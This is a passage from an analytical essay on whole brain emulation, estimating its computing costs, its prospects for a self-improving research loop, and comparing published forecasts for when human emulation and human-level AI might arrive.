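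Sandberg notes that an overhang could also build up for emulations if neuroscience holds them back. Hanson divides the neuroscience into scanning and cell models. If sufficiently powerful computers arrive last, he expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scanning arrives last, the transition would be narrow but still anticipated. If cell models arrive last, it would be narrow and surprising, presumably because the scans and computers would already be available when a model works.

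A computer big enough to run a copied brain already exists, so the obstacle now is neuroscience. Running even one copy would be expensive, though, and a workforce would need many. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years and the neuroscience takes another 25 years, then by the time the first copy works, the same budget could run about 1,000 times as many copies as it could today. A passage apparently from Bostrom's book, quoted on a page titled *brain emulation*, suggests that this surplus of computing power, called the overhang, would be smaller than for AI, because emulation uses a computer less efficiently.

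### Which kinds of copy qualify

Even if grown tissue satisfies the first premise, it fails the second. A complete grown brain would have to learn everything from the beginning. Like the ordinary people Hanson describes in Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, it would run at a fixed speed, take decades to build and need individual training. Biologists could edit its genes but would have to wait years to learn whether an edit had made it more intelligent. Nobody could duplicate what it had learned. Grafts might eventually enhance living people, but Chalmers sees such enhancement as at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because a biological core limits speed.

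A neuromorphic chip could make the second premise easier to satisfy, because engineers can copy a digital network and some analogue chips are much faster than a brain. But it can't satisfy the first premise, because it still needs a network to run. A network that engineers design themselves is an AI on unusual hardware, while one taken from a brain map is an emulation and faces all the same gaps in the biology.

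That leaves software emulation, which satisfies the premises only if it learns and is cheap to run. An emulation with fixed synapses could not remember yesterday's experiment. Hanson imagines employers using "spurs", copies that start work rested, finish a task of perhaps an hour and then end, but even a spur has to remember how the task began. Errors in the learning rules can build up, so developers would have to watch a learning emulation for months before trusting its research.

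### What the first emulations would cost

The 2026 LessWrong memo that estimated the number of chips an emulation would need also estimated its price and speed. It is one author's estimate, written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which did many of the calculations. The central case uses 20,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, at $2 an hour each:

`20,000 chips × $2 per hour = $40,000 per hour`

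Running one emulation for a year would cost about $350 million, or between half and twice that across the memo's range.

Coordination between the chips limits the speed, because all of them must finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds. Calculating the neurons' behaviour takes about 11, which leaves about 9 for exchanging spikes. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, so the calculation alone takes too long. More chips would shorten the calculation, but at 100 times human speed the whole step would have to fit into 1 microsecond, about as long as one message takes to cross the network and return.

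This conflicts with Hanson's assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed up to about a million times human speed. He has specialised hardware in mind, which might well outperform a cluster of H100s. But many of his predictions, including that the typical worker will think a thousand times faster than a person, depend on hardware that nobody has designed.

By the end of 2027, the memo projects, the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s. One percent of them could run

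`1,000,000 chips ÷ 20,000 chips per emulation = 50 emulations`

A human researcher works about 2,000 hours a year. If an emulation needs rest, as a person does, and works 12 of every 24 hours it experiences, it would do the work of 2.2 researchers at human speed and 11 at five times human speed. All 50 emulations would then match between 110 and 550 researchers, at a cost of $17.5 billion a year. At the memo's price of $200 an hour for a senior knowledge worker, the same money would pay for almost 44,000 people.

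Copying a brilliant scientist would help, and identical colleagues might work together unusually well, but neither advantage is likely to make up a difference of 80 to 400 times. All the AI chips in the projection could run 5,000 emulations, equal to at most about 55,000 researchers. By the memo's estimate, the hardware for one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

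### If the cost fell a thousandfold

The picture changes completely if each emulation needs 20 chips instead of 20,000:

| | First emulations | A thousand times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour of running | $40,000 | $40 |
| Number on 1% of the projected chips | 50 | 50,000 |
| Equivalent human researchers | 110–550 | 110,000–550,000 |
| Cost per hour of work, including rest | $16,000–80,000 | $16–80 |

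Emulated scientists would then cost much less than human ones. They might also run faster than the table assumes, because 20 chips are easier to coordinate than 20,000. But $16 an hour is still far above subsistence in most of the world, so Hanson's economy, in which emulations do nearly all work, would need further savings. He estimates that spurs could cut costs by a factor of two or three, because employers don't pay for the worker's rest, but they lose whatever each spur learns.

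There is some reason to think compression could cut the computing an emulation needs a thousandfold. Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed for human abilities is several hundred times lower than the memo's estimate for an efficiently run emulation. If he is right, most of an emulation's arithmetic reproduces biological detail that its abilities do not require.

The difficulty is memory, which determines how many chips an emulation needs. Twenty H100s hold 1.6 terabytes. Divided among 170 trillion synapses, that is less than a tenth of a bit each, too little to record whether a given synapse exists, let alone its strength. The compressed model would have to exploit patterns shared by huge numbers of synapses, or replace the wiring with something that behaves similarly. By the survey's definitions, it would probably be a simulation of the person rather than an emulation. That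 difference would probably matter to someone hoping to survive as a copy, though it might not matter to an employer who wanted research done.

One way to make such a model is distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate a large one. The small network could learn quickly if it could imitate the activity of each brain region separately, because each hour of running the emulation would then provide far more information than the emulation's speech and actions alone. The memo's author guesses that a distilled model could reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour with fairly little computation, but is much less confident about months or years.

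Collecting training examples of long-term behaviour would require running the full emulation for a long time. At five times human speed, ten years of its experience would take two years and cost $700 million. A large technology company could afford that, although one life might not provide enough examples. If the emulation were a person, the company would also have made someone live for ten years to produce training data.

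### Whether the loop would keep going

Suppose emulations become cheap enough to do most of the research on their own efficiency. If they find a way to run on half the chips, their owners can run twice as many of them. Whether the next halving then comes sooner depends on a number that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* calls r. Roughly, r is how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If S is efficiency and the amount of research done each year is proportional to S, then

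`growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)`

When r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and those working at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. Both effects lower r. Hanson argues in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that progress in some fields has grown with roughly the square root of the number of researchers. On that rule, the thousandfold increase in the table would speed up research about 32-fold. He adds that an emulation running a million times faster than a person would cost at least a million times as much as one running at ordinary speed, so a million fast emulations would cost at least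 as much as a trillion ordinary-speed ones. His forecast in the same essay that conventional AI would need centuries more now looks much too slow, but his point about returns doesn't depend on it.

Emulations may have less room to improve than AI software. In Forethought's model, progress slows as software approaches the limit of its efficiency. An emulation could reach its limit early, because its developers can remove only so much before it stops being a copy, whereas AI developers can discard a whole design and start again. Emulated researchers might work on AI instead, in which case they would set off an intelligence explosion in AI software rather than in emulation. This fits Chalmers's view that another method must take over from emulation.

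The alternative is to edit the emulations, but engineers can't expect to improve a brain they don't understand. Hanson compares learning from brain circuits to learning to program by reading someone else's tangled code. Supporters can reply that evolution improved brains without anyone understanding them, and that developers could similarly make random changes to thousands of copies, test them all and keep the best.

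Testing altered copies would have an advantage over experimenting on people, but the first emulations would be too expensive for it. Testing one altered copy for a month would cost $29 million, so testing 1,000 would cost $29 billion. If costs fell a thousandfold, testing all 1,000 would cost $29 million. The tests would have to be long, because a change that helps with puzzles might damage motivation or memory. Some of the altered copies might also suffer.

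Then there is the world outside the computer. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes a list by Sandberg of things that might limit how fast intelligence could improve itself, including experiments, investment and the supply of hardware. Its authors say they can refute the case that such limits rule out an explosion. They may be right about that, but limits can still make one much slower. If a fraction f of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments or equipment, and the rest runs s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

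`1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)`

If 20% of a project's time goes to steps that faster thinking can't shorten, researchers who think five times faster finish it 2.8 times sooner, and those who think a thousand times faster finish it only about five times sooner. Research on emulations could involve a lot of waiting, because neurons grown for measurement take months to mature.

Chip factories also take years to build. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought replies that AI could improve a great deal without new chips, through better algorithms and training methods. This answers the objection for AI, but it works for emulations only while better software can still greatly reduce the computing they need.

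A slow and expensive first emulation could still matter, because costs fall. If computing prices fell at the rate supposed earlier, that alone would make emulations a thousand times cheaper in 25 years, even without compression. The enormous cost of mapping a brain would also be paid only once, since every later copy could use the same file. The first emulation might therefore begin a transition that took decades, slower than Bostrom expects but fast by historical standards. How much the emulations contributed would also depend on what AI could do by then.

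### Human values

Some people favour emulation because they think it would be safer than AI. Chalmers expects emulations to have much the same basic values as the people they came from, whereas the designers of an AI have to find a way to give it values. Sandberg also thought in 2010 that emulation had an advantage here.

The advantage depends on how accurate the copy is. Drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change a person's personality, and errors in an emulation's chemistry might do the same. Edits to increase its intelligence could change its values further. Even a perfect copy of a kind person could multiply and perhaps think faster than everyone else, a situation no human has faced.

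Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could be better at solving problems that require global cooperation, but also at overriding everyone else's values. If emulated researchers built a more powerful AI, they would still have to make it safe.

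## Whether brain replication or artificial intelligence arrives first

A brain emulation would matter most if it arrived before AI could do the same work. Most forecasters expect AI to reach human level first, often by decades. But forecasts of both have a poor record, and forecasters define the two goals differently. The brain replication forecasts that give dates are for software emulation, not for grown tissue or brain-like chips.

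### Earlier forecasts of a copied brain

In July 2009, Henry Markram made the best-known forecast, promising a simulated human brain within ten years. He had not delivered it by the tenth anniversary, as *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) noted. Markram was stricter about other people's claims. When IBM's Dharmendra Modha announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, Markram called the work a "hoax" and a "scam", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* IBM's simulated neurons were far simpler than Markram's, so the two men disagreed partly about what counts as simulating a brain.

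Markram repeated his ten-year forecast when the Human Brain Project began in 2013. The project received only €607 million of its planned €1 billion, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. More money would not have produced the missing wiring map, because nobody had a practical way to make one. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved in the project, doubts that it would have won its funding without such an ambitious goal. That is a good reason to discount forecasts from people who are raising money.

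Ray Kurzweil also expected AI to come first. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that computers would pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, and he called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading a person. Neither date has passed. He thought studying the brain would help produce effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Today's language models arguably meet that deadline, but their developers did not build them by reverse-engineering a brain.

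In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the computing needed to model electrical activity in branching neurons would become affordable between 2033 and 2068, and the computing needed to track single molecules between 2111 and 2201. They concluded that if electrical detail is enough, human emulation should be possible before 2050, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

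*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) predicted that the main obstacles would be computing power and funding for scanning, and that researchers could try to emulate an invertebrate immediately. Eighteen years later, a computer large enough to run some models of the human brain exists, but nobody has emulated even a worm. The roadmap underestimated how hard it would be to measure what neurons and synapses do.

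Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the uncertainty into a probability. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. In each one it picked at random the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for computer prices, and the years when scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation then arrives at

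`the latest of (computing date, scanning date, neuroscience date)`

Early dates are unlikely because every requirement must be met. If each of three independent requirements had an even chance of being met by 2050, the chance of all three being met by then would be 1 in 8.

Among the simulated futures in Sandberg's model where brain emulation arrived, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064, and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040. In 20% of all the simulated futures, computers never became powerful enough. When he used an older set of computer prices, that share rose to 51%, but the median date for the rest only moved from 2064 to 2059. He describes the model as mostly a way of combining his own guesses, so the accuracy of the dates depends on those guesses.

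### Current forecasts for emulation

Max Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast in his Asimov Press essay. He expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars.

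Schons calls these dates optimistic. He says mouse emulation could take ten years longer and human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, which would put human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. His budget is also optimistic, since he estimates that mapping the brain alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. He is describing a generic human brain built from many people's data, not a copy of a specific person's brain.

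The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fish and the fly, and "a few decades" for a human. But it was reporting on the survey that Schons led and one of the institute's own scientists co-wrote, so its figures are not independent support. The survey describes it only as plausible that researchers will soon take the next step, which is to record nearly every neuron in such small brains, spike by spike. Nobody has yet done this in any animal.

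Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about early 2028, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mapping programme run by the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. Eon could probably run 70 million simulated neurons by its deadline, but it would have to guess most of their connections, so the result would not be an emulation in the survey's sense.

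In October 2025, 173 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and update forecasts, had a combined estimate of November 2073 for the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). That is about 25 years after Schons's optimistic date, but within his margin of error.

### Current forecasts for human-level AI

In July 2026, forecasters answering Metaculus's two main questions about general AI expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker standard is a short list of tests, including conversation, school mathematics and a video game. The stronger one also requires the system to withstand hours of hostile questioning, do well in exams and programming, and assemble a complicated model car. A system could pass all these tests and still be unable to do many jobs.

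The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding definition for its panel of experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert expected this in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047. These dates assume that it happens before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of reaching this standard by 2050 is roughly

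`0.8 × 0.5 = 40%`

Much of the 15- to 18-year gap between Metaculus and the panel may come from these definitions. The rest is disagreement about the pace of progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would need about seven doublings, or about two and a half years, to go from tasks that take a skilled person two working days to tasks that take a working year. But the trend is based mostly on software tasks with clear goals and may not hold for messier work.

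Forecast dates for AI have also been getting earlier. In surveys published in 2017 and 2019, AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2060. On Metaculus, the date for the stronger standard moved from 2040 in October 2022 to 2032 less than four years later. The optimistic date for human emulation, unlike Markram's, which moved later, has stayed near the middle of the century since 2008.

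### Which pairs of forecasts put emulation first

The table combines each forecast for human emulation with each forecast for AI, taking "late 2040s" to mean 2048.

| Human emulation | AI in 2032 (Metaculus) | AI in 2047 (superforecasters) | AI in 2050 (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 (Schons, optimistic) | AI first by 16 years | About the same time | Emulation first by 2 years |
| 2053 (Sandberg, earliest quarter) | AI first by 21 years | AI first by 6 years | AI first by 3 years |
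| 2064 (Sandberg, median) | AI first by 32 years | AI first by 17 years | AI first by 14 years |
| 2068–2098 (Schons, with delays) | AI first by 36–66 years | AI first by 21–51 years | AI first by 18–48 years |
| 2073 (Metaculus) | AI first by 41 years | AI first by 26 years | AI first by 23 years |

Emulation comes clearly first in only one of the 15 combinations, which pairs the earliest date for emulation with the latest date for AI. Even then, the panel's standard for AI is higher than the one for emulation, because it requires AI to outperform top professionals in every field, which an emulation of an average person would not do. AI that fell just short of that standard would already be doing a great deal of human work.

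Single dates hide a lot of uncertainty, so emulation has a better chance than the table suggests. In Sandberg's model, the chance of emulation by 2053 is 20%, after allowing for the futures in which it never arrives. On the panel's figures, the chance that AI has not met its standard by then is nearly 60%. If the two were independent, the chance of an emulation by 2053 with no such AI would be about

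`0.20 × 0.58 ≈ 12%`

In October 2025, the 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave emulation a 1.3% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. To count, an emulated human must be functioning, lasting and sane, and must exist before any other digital system equals people in most or all core cognitive abilities. The question closes in 2060, so an emulation that came first after that would not count.

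The lower figure is more plausible. The 12% estimate relies on a 2014 model, the slower of the AI forecasts, and the assumption that the two fields progress independently, but each field affects the other.

### How much AI could speed up emulation

AI already traces neurons, corrects wiring maps and helps fit models to recordings. Better AI would improve these and might also design more informative experiments. Schons still doubts that it will bring about human brain emulation much earlier than the dates he gives, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

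The 2026 LessWrong memo considers the extreme case, in which superintelligent AI already exists and sets out to emulate a person. Its author estimates that the project would take about six months at the very least, and could easily take more than a year. Three stages have to happen largely in order:

- The AI has to learn how neurons and synapses change with experience. Neurons grown for these experiments take one to three months to mature, however clever the experimenter is.
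- It then has to test the whole method on at least one mouse, and probably on several. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the scan missed an important molecule, nobody could go back and measure it.
- Finally, it has to preserve, expand, stain and image a human brain. The chemistry alone takes several weeks. Finishing the imaging within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and finishing in three months would take four times as many.

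The AI might avoid some of the laboratory work in the first stage by simulating the molecules in a synapse. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one but provides more information. Better algorithms could close the cost gap.

The six-month figure also assumes about $10 billion of equipment and success on the first attempt. Testing the finished emulation could take another six months, because even at five times human speed it would need more than two months to simulate a year of experience.

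Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much longer delay. On a question written by the user will_aldred (2024), they put the chance of human mind uploading five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence at 1%. This does not directly contradict the memo, which is about how fast a determined superintelligence could upload a mind, not whether anyone would want it to. Once AI could do most intellectual work cheaply, there would be less commercial reason to spend billions on copying a person. Governments might also forbid it, since the scan would kill a living volunteer.

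If the memo is right, human-level AI in 2032 could lead to brain emulation by the mid-2030s, several decades before the date forecast on Metaculus, though AI would still have come first.

### How much brain research could speed up AI

Brain research could also advance AI, which would make emulation less likely to arrive first. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that a push towards emulation might produce brain-inspired AI before it produced an emulation, because engineers can use a principle learned from the brain without copying a whole brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good for humanity, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, because it would advance AI without delivering an emulated person. The Allen Institute lists the effect on AI as a benefit, suggesting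 that emulation research could lead to AI that learns more efficiently.

History supports this argument less than people often suppose. The LessWrong memo sorts 20 major ideas in machine learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. The influence was strong for only two: the artificial neural network, from 1958, and the convolutional network, from 1989, which processes images in a way loosely based on the visual cortex. It was weak for five more and absent for the other 13, including backpropagation (the standard way of training a network) and the transformer.

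Ideas have sometimes moved from artificial intelligence to neuroscience. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the gap between expected and actual rewards. Neuroscientists found in 1997 that dopamine neurons signal a similar gap.

The memo uses this history to estimate how much sooner AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation. It attributes 3% of AI progress to neuroscience, and assumes that $100 million is 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience:

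`0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days`

The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days. Both inputs are guesses, and the method assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as a dollar spent on other research into how brains compute. Spending on emulation could help more, because emulation researchers look for the rules by which neurons learn.

An average effect of one day can also include a small chance of a much larger effect. Suppose, as the memo does at one point, that neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of making a discovery that brings AI forward by five years. If $100 million buys 0.7% of a decade's research, it has about a 1 in 700 chance of producing that discovery. The average effect is still less than three days, but anyone who thinks faster AI would be dangerous might reasonably worry about the small chance of a five-year acceleration.

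### What could reverse the order

Funding on the scale of AI investment would help emulation most directly. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and according to the memo, it receives low tens of millions of dollars a year. AI receives hundreds of billions, so a fraction of one year's AI spending would cover Schons's whole budget for a human emulation. With that money, laboratories could map and record many small animals at once, and start building equipment for mice before finishing the work on flies.

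But more funding can't eliminate all of the delay. Schons's small-brain stage would end between 2029 and 2034, and the Metaculus forecast for general AI falls in the middle of that period. Researchers would still need to emulate a mouse brain and then a human one. More funding could therefore put emulation first only if human-level AI is at least a decade or two away, and investors have little reason to provide that funding while AI offers quicker returns.

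A long international pause in AI development could also give emulation time to catch up, if it began before AI reached human level. The difficulty is keeping it in place. If a pause has a constant yearly risk h of collapsing, the chance that it lasts T years is

`e^(−hT)`

The pause would have to last about 22 years to reach Schons's optimistic date. If it had a 5% risk of ending each year, it would have a 33% chance of lasting that long, and with a 10% risk only 11%. It would also have to allow the AI tools that trace neurons, and eventually a cluster of many thousands of chips to run the emulation. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that the cluster was running a brain emulation and not training an AI.

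The LessWrong memo considers a pause that begins later, when AI is already capable enough to help build an emulation in about a year. Such a pause would be much easier to sustain for long enough, and it might let emulated people take part in decisions about more powerful AI, but it would not change whether AI or emulation came first. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation beforehand would make it ready about 0.3 months sooner. Even if the pause's risk of collapse were at the level that makes this head start most valuable, the spending would raise the chance of finishing before the pause ended by less than one percentage point.

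The remaining possibility is that current AI methods stop improving well short of human level. The median member of the expert panel sees a 20% chance that AI won't meet the institute's standard this century. A stall would do little to slow emulation, because the tools that already trace neurons would keep working. But for emulation to arrive first, the stall would have to last more than 20 years, even on Schons's optimistic dates. It would also make discoveries about the brain far more valuable to AI companies, which would be looking for new ideas. A learning rule taken from a fly or a mouse might be enough to restart progress in AI before anyone completes an emulation.
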